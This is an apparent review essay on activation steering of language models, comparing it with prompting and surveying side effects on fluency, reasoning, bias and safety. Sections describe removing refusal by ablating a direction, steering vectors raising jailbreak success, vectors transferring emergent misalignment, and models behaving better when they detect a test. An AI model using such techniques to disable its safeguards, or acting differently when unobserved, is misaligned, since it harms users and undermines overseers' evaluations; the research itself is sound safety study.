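In 2024 Anthropic increased the activation of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began talking about the bridge. That October the company published a test of whether steering 29 features in the same way could reduce social bias. One of them, a neutrality feature, lowered bias on nine social dimensions without harming the text. Other features had side effects that were hard to predict, and steering at extreme strengths made the answers less coherent. *Steering Language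 Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) describes the outcome of Anthropic's test as less bias but worse performance, and reports similar results from steering refusal.

AxBench followed in 2025 with a much larger comparison of steering, prompting and fine-tuning, on 500 concepts. Its main finding was that simple baselines outperformed sparse-autoencoder features. AxBench rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Newer steering methods have overtaken prompting on this score. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope to test whether these methods still beat prompting when the evaluation includes losses that AxBench does not measure.

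### Twenty-three methods compared

SteerScope covers 19 methods that intervene on activations, two that fine-tune the model and two that prompt it. One prompting method uses a short instruction that a language model writes for each concept, and the other uses a fixed sentence telling the model to bring in the concept even if doing so makes no sense. Yang and colleagues ran all 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested most of the activation methods at 14 strengths. They had 72 pairs of answers for building the intervention for each of the 500 concepts.

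Eleven of the 15 metrics measure side effects. To combine them, Yang and colleagues take each score's loss compared with the unsteered model, divide it by the length of the scale, and average:

side effect = (1/11) Σ (unsteered scoreⱼ − steered scoreⱼ) / rangeⱼ

The sign is reversed for scores where lower is better, such as social bias. Suppose fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its 0–2 scale, accuracy on MMLU falls from 55 to 50 per cent, and nothing else changes. As fractions of each scale, the losses are 0.2 and 0.05, so the combined side effect, averaged over 11 metrics, is 0.25/11, or 0.023. This average can hide a large loss on one metric. If only accuracy in mathematics fell, by 55 points, the result would be 0.05, the same as for a loss of 5 points on every metric. Improvements on some metrics also cancel losses on others.

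On both models, any activation method that produced more of the intended effect than the written prompt also had a larger combined side effect. The strongest activation method, A-PSR, learns to imitate what the written prompt does to the activations and adjusts its strength from token to token. At its best AxBench setting, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

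The table shows two of the side effects for a subset of 50 concepts, with English prompts and each method at its best AxBench setting. All figures are changes on the 0–2 scales.

| Method | 2B: gain in concept | 2B: loss of relevance | 2B: loss of fluency | 9B: gain in concept | 9B: loss of relevance | 9B: loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
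| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The task itself causes some loss of relevance, because the model has to work an unrelated concept into its answer. But A-PSR lost more than four times as much relevance as the written prompt on both models, while producing about a third more of the effect. The mean difference, which Panickssery and colleagues used, did worse than the written prompt in all six columns. Its results also depend heavily on which examples are used when there are few of them. With 24 examples per concept, it raised the smaller model's AxBench score by only 0.03 on average, while the typical variation between training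 sets was 0.04.

Methods that train an intervention generally had better trade-offs than those that extract a direction from activations. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training gives a method feedback on the resulting behaviour, while averaging activations does not.

### How far the result depends on weights and models

Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the combined side effect with a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method, at any strength, expressed the concept more than the written prompt did and had a smaller side effect.

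| How they drew the weights | Nothing beat the prompt, 2B | Nothing beat the prompt, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| All combinations equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The result therefore hardly depends on the weights unless a developer cares about only a few of the metrics, and even then another method ranks first in only about one case in ten. The test does not cover errors in the scores or the choice of metrics. Rankings of the methods differed from metric to metric, especially on the smaller model, possibly because it could solve too few of the harder problems for its scores to fall much. For a developer with a specific use in mind, the separate scores are more useful.

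"Nothing beat the prompt" is also a weaker claim than it may seem, because the prompt did not beat A-PSR either. A-PSR had both a larger effect and larger side effects than the prompt, and someone who needs the larger effect might reasonably accept the side effects.

The choice of models is a more serious limitation than the weights. Both belong to one family, and neither has more than 9 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 77 per cent of the way through the smaller model but 48 per cent through the larger. They chose this layer to match earlier work on three of the methods, and other methods might have done better at a different layer. The task may also favour prompting, because a request to mention a topic is easy to put into words. A tendency to flatter users, for example, may be harder to remove by instruction.

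The judge's ratings are also somewhat uncertain. The evidence for them comes from AxBench, where five people each rated 30 steered texts. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between one person and another. The judge is therefore about as good as a single human rater, though the human raters did not agree very closely. The judge was also given at most 128 tokens of each answer, so its ratings would not reflect repetition that began after that point.

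### When weak steering helps

At low strengths, some vectors improved unrelated abilities. To see whether the direction mattered, Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors and tested Gemma-2-2B on MMLU again. The gains disappeared or turned into losses.

A vector that overlaps slightly with a direction useful for answering exam questions would produce this pattern. Suppose steering changes accuracy by 10α − 50α² points, where the first term comes from the overlap and the second from general disruption. Accuracy then rises by 0.5 points at α = 0.1 and falls by 1.5 at α = −0.1. It also falls by 1.5 points at α = 0.3, where the disruption outweighs the benefit. A vector that only disrupted the model would lower accuracy equally in both directions.

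The losses after reversal are better evidence for this explanation than the disappearing gains, since a lucky gain would also tend to disappear in a second test. The reversal test covered only one benchmark and one model, but it takes little extra effort to add to any sweep. A small gain on a benchmark does not prove that a vector is harmless, since the same overlap may do damage elsewhere.

### Prompts in other languages

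Yang and colleagues chose steering strengths in English, then used the same strengths with the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With most methods, the models' responses still expressed the concept about as strongly, but the side effects grew. Among the 13 methods with a clear effect on Gemma-2-2B, relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11, and fluency fell more for 9. On Gemma-2-9B, the counts were 14 and 10 out of 15.

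HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a vector from a description of the concept. On the smaller model, its effect stayed at about 0.80 points in both languages, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 in English to 0.72 in Korean, and its loss of fluency rose from 0.16 to 0.45. The written prompt's loss of relevance also rose, but only from 0.11 to 0.20. FLAS did lose more than half its effect on the smaller model. A company that serves Korean users should therefore repeat the whole panel in Korean, because checking only that the vector still works would miss most of the damage.

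### One fixed strength under changed conditions

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested a wider set of changes. They compared four recipes for steering vectors on eight behaviours, all with multiple-choice questions. For each model and recipe they chose one strength and then kept it fixed, as a developer would after release. A vector had to pass three tests, which they call gates. For refusal, they published verdicts on two recipes in four models, which makes eight settings:

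| Gate | Requirement | Settings that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Probability of the intended answer at least 0.70 and up by at least 0.15, accuracy up by at least 5 points, and little variation between inputs | 0 of 8 |
| Ability | Average accuracy on four general tests down by no more than 2 points | 4 of 8 |
| Robustness | At least 80 per cent of the probability kept in the worst of six changed conditions | 1 of 8 |

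The four settings that preserved ability all used the mean difference. The other method, which trains a linear classifier to find the direction, lowered scores by between 5 and 11 points. A third method, which uses the main direction of variation among the contrast pairs, cut Llama-2-7B's reading comprehension accuracy by 20 points on average over the eight behaviours, compared with 10 for the classifier and 0.3 for the mean difference. In the 13-billion-parameter version, none of the three lowered accuracy by more than about 4 points.

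Ding and colleagues suggest that the classifier's direction interferes more with directions the model uses for other tasks. But in Llama-2-7B, its overlap with them was only slightly higher than the mean difference's, at 0.086 compared with 0.078. The classifier's vector also shifted the activations about 64 times as far, which seems a likelier reason for the loss. Both vectors brought the probability of refusal to 0.77, so the mean difference was still clearly the better choice for that task.

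Seven of the eight settings would have passed the robustness test if it had left out Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of characters. The other five conditions were a vector built from less data, an assigned role, a conflicting rule, numbered instead of lettered options, and translation into Chinese. Under Base64, every setting scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on two-option questions, about what guessing would give. Ding and colleagues report no unsteered scores for comparison, so the models may have been unable to read the questions even without steering.

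The one setting that passed did so partly because it was weak to begin with. The mean difference in Gemma-7B had a probability of only 0.58 on ordinary questions, so a fall to 0.48 still left 83 per cent of the original value. In Llama-2-7B, a fall from 0.77 to 0.51 left 66 per cent. A better measure would compare the steered model with the unsteered one under each condition and report how much of the difference remains.

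### Reasoning under feature steering

Multiple-choice tests that take the model's answer directly can miss damage to its written reasoning. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) had Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters reason in writing before answering 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer tool on 14 descriptions of desired behaviour. The tool takes a description such as "be funny", writes contrasting examples and picks sparse-autoencoder features that separate them. A judge rated behaviour and coherence on a scale up to 5.

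| Model and measure | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

The losses vary widely around their averages. In the 8B model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 61 per cent, but steering towards an educational style cut it to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing among four options. Most of these losses are larger than the 10 points that Raj found on school mathematics.

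Some of this drop in accuracy reflects missing tags rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required tag, and incoherent text often lacked it. They also tested only the strength that Goodfire recommends, and a lower one might have been much less harmful. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites a study of another feature-based method in which low strengths changed behaviour while preserving abilities, but higher strengths increasingly harmed them.

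Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance, but their prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger. Because it changed behaviour so little, it is not surprising that it did no harm. A fair comparison would need a more effective prompt or a weaker vector, so that both had about the same effect.

### Invented facts in summaries

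Some kinds of damage are easier to see in a summary, because a reader can check it against the original. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and built mean-difference vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity from 100 contrast pairs each. They tested strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 texts.

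As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the article when the vector pushed towards positive sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, presumably because new events can support a change of tone more easily than a change of vocabulary. Braun and colleagues drew these observations from examples and did not measure how often the problems occurred. In Llama 8B, overlap with human-written summaries stayed stable for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Quality was substantially worse in all the models at strengths above 2 or below −2, though it declined less in larger models.

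The first stage is more dangerous for users because the summary still reads well. A fluency score would not detect the problem, and a judge given only the summary might not either. A panel for a summarising tool should therefore check each claim against the source.

Braun and colleagues found few effects on other properties, except that toxicity steering made summaries more negative. But they measured only four properties, while Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours.

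Steering did have stronger effects than prompting in small models. Llama 1B's summaries of news articles had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for optimism raised this to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models the two methods were about equally effective, and prompting had almost no effect on quality.

### The case for steering

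The main argument for steering is that its strength is adjustable. A developer can set α to 0.5 or 0.6, while a prompt has no comparable setting. Nobody knows in advance how much more cheerful the prompt "Be slightly more cheerful" will make the model.

Steering can also express a concept more strongly than a given prompt does. At the settings in the SteerScope comparison, three activation methods had a stronger effect than either prompt on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-9B, seven had a stronger effect than the written prompt, but the crude fixed prompt was stronger than all of them, with a gain of 1.45 compared with 1.41 for A-PSR. A-PSR lost less relevance than the fixed prompt, 0.20 points compared with 0.51, but more fluency. Steering may therefore be a better way to get a very strong effect even when a prompt can produce one.

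Yang and colleagues also gave steering an advantage in these comparisons by trying most of the activation methods at 14 strengths but each prompting method with only one wording per concept. Prompting might have had a stronger effect, fewer side effects or both if they had chosen from 14 wordings.

A developer can also combine steering with prompting. In Gemma 12B, Braun and colleagues needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point with steering alone, but only 0.5 with a matching prompt. The combination also amplified the damage at high strengths, but at moderate strengths it gave the best trade-off in their study. In tests by Sprejer and colleagues, adding a prompt to Auto Steer recovered some of the lost accuracy in both models but strengthened the behaviour only in the smaller one.

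The company with the conciseness vector should therefore run its panel on three versions of the assistant: one with a prompt that asks for short answers, one with the vector, and one with the prompt and a weaker vector. It should try several wordings of the prompt and several strengths of the vector, and compare versions whose answers are about the same length. If the prompt alone makes the answers short enough and omits fewer warnings than the other versions, the company doesn't need the vector.

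## Side effects on refusal, truthfulness and bias

A steered model can write fluently, pass a general knowledge test and still comply with dangerous requests, flatter its users or judge people by stereotypes. Users are less likely to notice these side effects than clumsy or repetitive text, so testers have to look for them.

### Nine areas of safety

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for such effects with 18 sets of test questions covering nine areas:

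- **Refusal** of harmful requests.
- **Hallucination**, which counts as two areas: contradicting a supplied text, and inventing facts that no source supports.
- **Bias**, also two areas: relying on stereotypes to answer a question, and agreeing with toxic statements about a group.
- **Social behaviour**: flattering the user, posing as a person, favouring the maker's own products and encouraging the user to stay in the conversation.
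- **Reasoning**, tested with science questions at two levels of difficulty and with long documents.
- **Truthfulness**: rejecting common misconceptions, and rephrasing a user's opinion without quietly changing it.
- **Moral and political judgement**.

Siu and colleagues steered behavior in five of these areas and scored all nine. They tried to reduce both kinds of hallucination and both kinds of bias, and to remove refusal so that the model would comply with harmful requests. They did not try to increase refusal, because earlier work had shown that this makes a model refuse everything.

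One study compared five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three of the methods add a vector and two remove a direction. For each combination, the study discarded any setting of layer and strength that changed next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1, then chose the remaining setting that worked best on the steered behaviour.

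They scored the intended effect as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 80 to 85 per cent counts as much as a rise from 20 to 40. For side effects, they took the root mean square of the changes in the n other scores:

side effect = √[(1/n) Σ (steered scoreⱼ − unsteered scoreⱼ)²]

Squaring the changes keeps gains on some tests from cancelling losses on others, as can happen in SteerScope's average. It also gives large changes more weight. A 20-point loss on only one of four tests produces a side effect of 10 points, while a 5-point loss on all four produces a side effect of 5 points.

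### Which behaviours moved together

The table gives the size of the side effects in percentage points, averaged over methods and models. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as better.

| Steered behaviour | Refusal | Hallucination | Bias | Social behaviour | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal | – | 3.2 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
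| Reducing hallucination | 0.8 | – | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Reducing bias | 0.7 | 2.2 | – | 3.7 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Removing refusal had the largest side effects, mainly on social behaviour and morality. In the worst case, a social score fell by 76 points. Flattery and attempts to hold on to the user both increased significantly. This may be because many test prompts give the model something to play along with, and a model that can no longer refuse will do so more often.

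Reasoning barely changed, so a tester who checked only reasoning would have cleared all of these interventions. The multiple-choice questions allowed only a single token for the answer, so this result does not conflict with the losses that Sprejer and colleagues found when models had to write out their reasoning.

Of 990 individual changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger and made up 84 per cent of the total squared size. The main exception was truthfulness after refusal was removed, where 70 per cent of the change was an improvement. This may be because a model that no longer objects to an opinion rephrases it more faithfully.

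The averages probably understate the side effects of successful refusal removal. On the questions used to choose settings, the two methods that remove a direction got the models to comply with 54 to 80 per cent of harmful requests, while the three that add a vector never got above 7 per cent. If those three also had no side effects, the figure for social behaviour under the two successful methods would be more than 20 points instead of 12.9.

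The hallucination row has a different problem, because part of it describes the side effects of vectors that did not work. In Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination slightly worse on the final test, although Siu and colleagues had picked the best setting for each. Ong and colleagues avoided this problem by validating each vector before adding it to their matrix.

Every setting in the table passed the check on ordinary instructions. The check is worth running, because without it side effects often more than doubled when the target was refusal or hallucination. But a vector can pass by hardly affecting the first token of everyday answers and still do considerable damage elsewhere.

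### Differences between models and methods

Side effects on social behaviour and on moral and political judgement exceeded 10 points in Llama and were around 5 in the other two models. Removing refusal severely damaged Llama's moral judgement and made it much more likely to agree with toxic statements, but had almost no effect on either in Qwen. Jailbreaking a model in this way therefore does not necessarily make it more bigoted. In all three Qwen sizes tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, removing refusal affected social behaviour more than any other area.

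When Siu and colleagues steered models to stop contradicting a supplied text, Gemma agreed more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. The largest shifts were 28 points to the left and 25 to the right. Siu and colleagues originally scored these questions by looking for the chosen answer in the model's text, but a steered model sometimes gave no valid answer. Comparing the probabilities of the two options gave very different results, so they switched to that method. With the first method, a tester could mistake a formatting error for a change in political leaning.

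Two vectors for the same purpose can also have different side effects. In Llama, vectors built with two different methods both reduced invented facts, but one made the model contradict supplied texts less often and the other made it do so more often. A developer who rebuilds a vector with another method therefore has to test it again.

The scores for social behaviour are the least certain. They come from GPT-4o, whose agreement with human raters on these questions averaged 0.71 in earlier work, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For refusal, the judge's agreement with people was 0.92. Siu and colleagues also limited free-text answers to 64 tokens and did not let the models reason first, so the results may not apply to longer answers or reasoning models.

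### Ordinary traits and jailbreaks

Siu and colleagues removed refusal on purpose, whereas Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors for other traits affect it unintentionally in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They built mean-difference vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They tested the vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates. The attack success rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful.

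Steering raised this rate by up to 57 per cent and lowered it by up to 50 per cent, according to the abstract. These are percentage points, because Li and colleagues define the change as the steered rate minus the unsteered one. A rise of 57 points would take a rate of 20 per cent to 77 per cent, while a relative rise of 57 per cent would take it to about 31 per cent.

Both figures are extremes from a large number of combinations. The average change, ignoring its direction, was much smaller:

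| Model | Plain requests (points) | First jailbreak template (points) | Second jailbreak template (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

The changes on plain requests may be partly chance. If steering flipped the outcome of ten requests out of 100 at random, the average absolute change would be about 2.5 points, which is close to most of the figures in that column. Changes of 20 points or more are far too large to explain this way. In the three larger Qwen models, the changes were several times as large with the jailbreak templates as with plain requests. Goyal and Daumé saw a similar contrast with vectors meant to reduce over-refusal, but most of the traits here have no obvious connection with refusal.

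The paper's opening example is harder to interpret. In it, steering alone raises Qwen 14B's attack success rate from 4 to 42 per cent. That 38-point rise is much larger than the same model's average of 3.3 points, and the paper elsewhere reports that changes on plain requests were typically below 15 points.

Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, presumably because it made the models more compliant. More surprisingly, steering towards coordination with other AI systems or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made the models more resistant. Reversing the vectors roughly reversed the effects, which is good evidence that the direction of steering matters. A developer who steers a model away from hostility to LGBTQ people could therefore make it easier to jailbreak.

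In the Qwen models, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered the attack success rate but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, so a lower attack success rate is not always an improvement. The vector for a model's awareness of being a text model reduced false refusals but made attacks more successful.

Li and colleagues argue that general ability was virtually unchanged, so the models were not simply broken. Their data support this only in part:

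- Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by up to 8.5 points, and Qwen 7B's rose by up to 12.3.
- Gemma scored 22 per cent on MMLU before steering, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the test could hardly have shown a loss.
- All four Qwen models had exactly the same accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, with and without steering. This would be odd if the vectors had been active during that test.

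The 14B and 32B models were among those whose resistance to jailbreaks changed most, but they kept most of their MMLU accuracy. Steering is therefore unlikely to have changed their resistance by damaging their general abilities.

The conclusion that larger models are more susceptible is less well supported. The 3B Qwen model changed least under the jailbreak templates, but the 32B model changed less than the 14B model under the first template. Li and colleagues also used the same range of multipliers for every model without dividing by activation length, so some of the difference between models may come from relative steering strength.

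### Vectors that look harmless

Two other studies suggest that an intervention can weaken safety without having any obvious connection to it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that random vectors and sparse-autoencoder features can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded more often with vectors designed for useful purposes, such as reducing refusals of innocent requests or making a model answer in a structured format like JSON.

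The two larger studies, *SteeringSafety* with five methods and Li and colleagues with nine traits, did not test random vectors. Their results therefore show how much safety changed, but not how much of that change a random vector would also have caused.

These findings are a good reason to run safety tests even on a vector meant to change only the format of an answer.

### Vectors taken from a fine-tuned model

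Researchers have known since 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model without such training.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and used the average difference between its activations and the original model's to steer the original. They then gave the steered model two standard sets of harmful requests covering 16 categories. An answer counted as misaligned only if a judge model rated it both harmful and coherent, so gibberish did not raise the score.

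The unsteered model scored close to zero on both sets. The steered model gave misaligned answers in all 16 categories, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. On one set, it scored higher than the fine-tuned model in three categories, the same in one and slightly lower in two. The steered model's harmful answers also contained less stray code, which could make them harder to detect. Vectors taken from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects.

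The rate of misaligned answers rose with steering strength and then fell as the output degenerated. A tester who tried only a high strength could therefore mistake a broken model for a safe one. The effect appeared in several model families, but its severity varied considerably with model size and layer.

The insecure-code vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original, so it contains everything that training changed. If training made the model broadly misaligned, a vector that reproduces the misalignment is accurate. A vector built from contrast pairs is meant to capture a single trait, because the pairs vary one behaviour and hold most other things constant. Any broad effect it has is an accident, caused by overlap or badly chosen examples. The label "insecure code" describes the training data and is a poor guide to the vector's effects.

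The results are therefore weak evidence that a conciseness or warmth vector would cause broad misalignment. According to Cao and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues found that the effects of their vectors generalised little from one domain to another. But Cao and colleagues cite Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), whose vector for steering a model towards vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated questions. Dunefsky and Cohan built that vector by optimisation, not from a fine-tuned model.

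"Misalignment" may also be too broad a term for what Cao and colleagues measured. Every request in their two main test sets is harmful, so a vector that only weakened refusal could raise the score in all 16 categories. Showing that the model's goals or values had changed would require harmful answers to ordinary questions, where refusal plays no part.

### When steering is part of the safety test

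AI developers also use steering to check their own safety evaluations. A model may behave better when it detects a test than it would with real users. Developers can investigate this by using a steering vector to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse. If it does, the cause could be the suppression of that representation or a side effect of the vector.

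Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an experiment of this kind. Anthropic built four vectors from pairs of prompts, only one of which indicated a test. In one pair, for example, one prompt described Claude as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as simply having a conversation. Anthropic then steered against each vector at every layer, with a strength of 0.1 relative to the average activation length in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept strange output negligible.

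As controls, Anthropic used several vectors built in the same way from sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. The system card calls these random vectors, but they are a stricter control than random numbers would be, because each one represents a real difference in meaning.

Only the testing-versus-conversation vector had a clear effect; the other three awareness vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In automated audits, where another model probes Claude in simulated conversations, suppressing this vector made Claude less likely to mention being tested and moderately more likely to misbehave. The increase was largest for cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, and smaller for deception and power-seeking. With the vector suppressed, Claude misbehaved more often than the unsteered Claude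 Opus 4.5 but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other tests showed no such increase. Claude's rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero, even where it mentioned far less often that it was being tested. Its scores for sycophancy and for helping to deceive users also stayed near zero. Accuracy on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly, so Anthropic found no evidence that Claude was underperforming on purpose.

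Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase seen in the audits. Claude may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Or Claude may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a situation looks like a test, in which case it would do the same with a real user who made a suspicious request.

The experiments on ordinary traits add a third explanation, that the vector weakens refusal directly, whatever Claude believes about being tested. Such a side effect would appear in cooperation with misuse. The controls make it unlikely that steering with just any vector of this size would have had the same effect, but they do not rule out an overlap with refusal. Sentences about trains have little to do with how an assistant treats a request, while the testing-versus-conversation prompts describe the assistant and its situation. Anthropic also matched the controls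 by length, not by how much they disrupted the output.

Of the four awareness vectors, the one that reduced talk of testing the most also increased misbehaviour the most. This is consistent with awareness having held misbehaviour back, but also with that vector simply being more powerful than the others.

The reassuring results are uncertain too, because Claude may have remained aware of the test without mentioning it. Anthropic checked for this in the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activations in words. With steering, Claude almost never mentioned that it was being tested. Unspoken awareness also fell substantially but remained fairly common, so the near-zero rate of blackmail does not show what Claude would do if it fully believed the situation was real.

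Biologists have the same problem when they block a protein to learn what it does. If the blocking compound also affects a second protein, they can mistake that protein's effects for those of the first. To check for this, they test the compound's selectivity and block the original protein in another way.

To test whether the awareness vector is selective, a laboratory could suppress it in conversations where neither the model's words nor its activations suggest that it suspects a test. If cooperation with misuse still rises, the loss of awareness cannot be the reason. The laboratory could also add vectors for unrelated assistant traits to the controls and match them all on how much they disrupt the model.

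The second remedy is to reduce the model's awareness of being tested by making the scenarios more realistic instead of steering. If misuse rises about as much as it did under steering, the reduced awareness is the more likely cause, but if it rises only under steering, the vector itself is more likely.

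## Predicting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues generated 1,920 texts to measure the side effects of each vector. Predicting side effects would save a lot of work for a developer with dozens of candidate vectors. Drug researchers already predict side effects from chemical similarity, because a drug that resembles the compounds known to bind a protein may bind it too.

In *Large Scale Prediction and Testing of Drug Activity on Side-Effect Targets*, Lounkine, Keiser and colleagues (2012) tried this on 656 approved drugs and 73 proteins linked to side effects. For each of the nearly 48,000 pairs, their program compared the drug with all the compounds known to bind the protein and estimated whether the resemblance could be due to chance. It flagged 1,644 pairs, of which a public database already listed 403. The researchers could check 1,042 of the others, and 48 per cent of those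 proved correct.

That figure combines two kinds of check. It counts 348 of the predicted pairs as confirmed because they appeared in private databases that the program had not used. The drug company Novartis tested the other 694 in the laboratory, where 151 were confirmed, 478 failed and 65 were unclear. For a pair that nobody has measured, the laboratory hit rate of 22 per cent is the better guide.

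Some hits would have been hard to guess. Chlorotrianisene, a synthetic oestrogen, turned out to block COX-1, an enzyme that aspirin also blocks, and this may explain why chlorotrianisene causes stomach pain. But the program missed some off-targets, and Lounkine and colleagues could look into these for only a few compounds. *Crowdsourced mapping of unexplored target space of kinase inhibitors* later reported that the same method missed all three kinase activities it was tried on. A newer model had predicted these activities, and experiments had confirmed them.

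### Similarity between vectors

The equivalent shortcut for steering is the cosine similarity of two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the toy vector (3, 4, 0) and a second vector (4, 3, 0), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Adding the first vector would move the activation almost as far along the second direction as along its own, so the second behaviour might increase too. Cosine similarity can be calculated without generating any text.

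This shortcut must sometimes fail, because cos(v, w) equals cos(w, v), but steering with v can affect w's behaviour differently from how steering with w affects v's. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of pairs on the three models (39, 95 and 53 pairs). When they split the prompts at random, on average at least 95 per cent of these opposite-sign pairs kept both signs in both halves.

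A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity gives the same prediction in both directions, so when two steering vectors' effects on each other's target behaviours have opposite signs, it gets one of the signs wrong. Across all the pairs with effects both ways, a symmetric measure could still get 87 to 91 per cent of the signs right, so asymmetry alone does not make cosine similarity useless.

In practice, it performs much worse than that ceiling. When Ong and colleagues used it to predict the side effects of held-out behaviours, it explained 6 per cent of the variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1 per cent on Gemma-3-12B and 19 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. Whitening, which corrects for the tendency of steering vectors to point broadly the same way, raised the Gemma figures to 22 and 23 per cent but lowered Qwen's. A tester would have to measure the side effects first to know whether to apply whitening.

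Raj found a similar limit with multiple-choice questions. Raj steered each of seven behaviours and measured the other six, at seven depths in four models, which gave 1,176 measurements. All of them used the same relative strength, so differences in strength could not obscure the relationship between the cosine and the signed effect. Their rank correlation was 0.29, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37 between models. This is weak but very unlikely to be chance, because none of the other 5,039 ways of assigning the seven behaviour labels gave a correlation as strong.

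When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation fell to 0.04. Size depended much more on depth. Vectors added about 42 per cent of the way through a model shifted other behaviours by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. Simple geometry can also fail to predict the intended effect. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation between how well a vector worked and how far apart its positive and negative examples lay.

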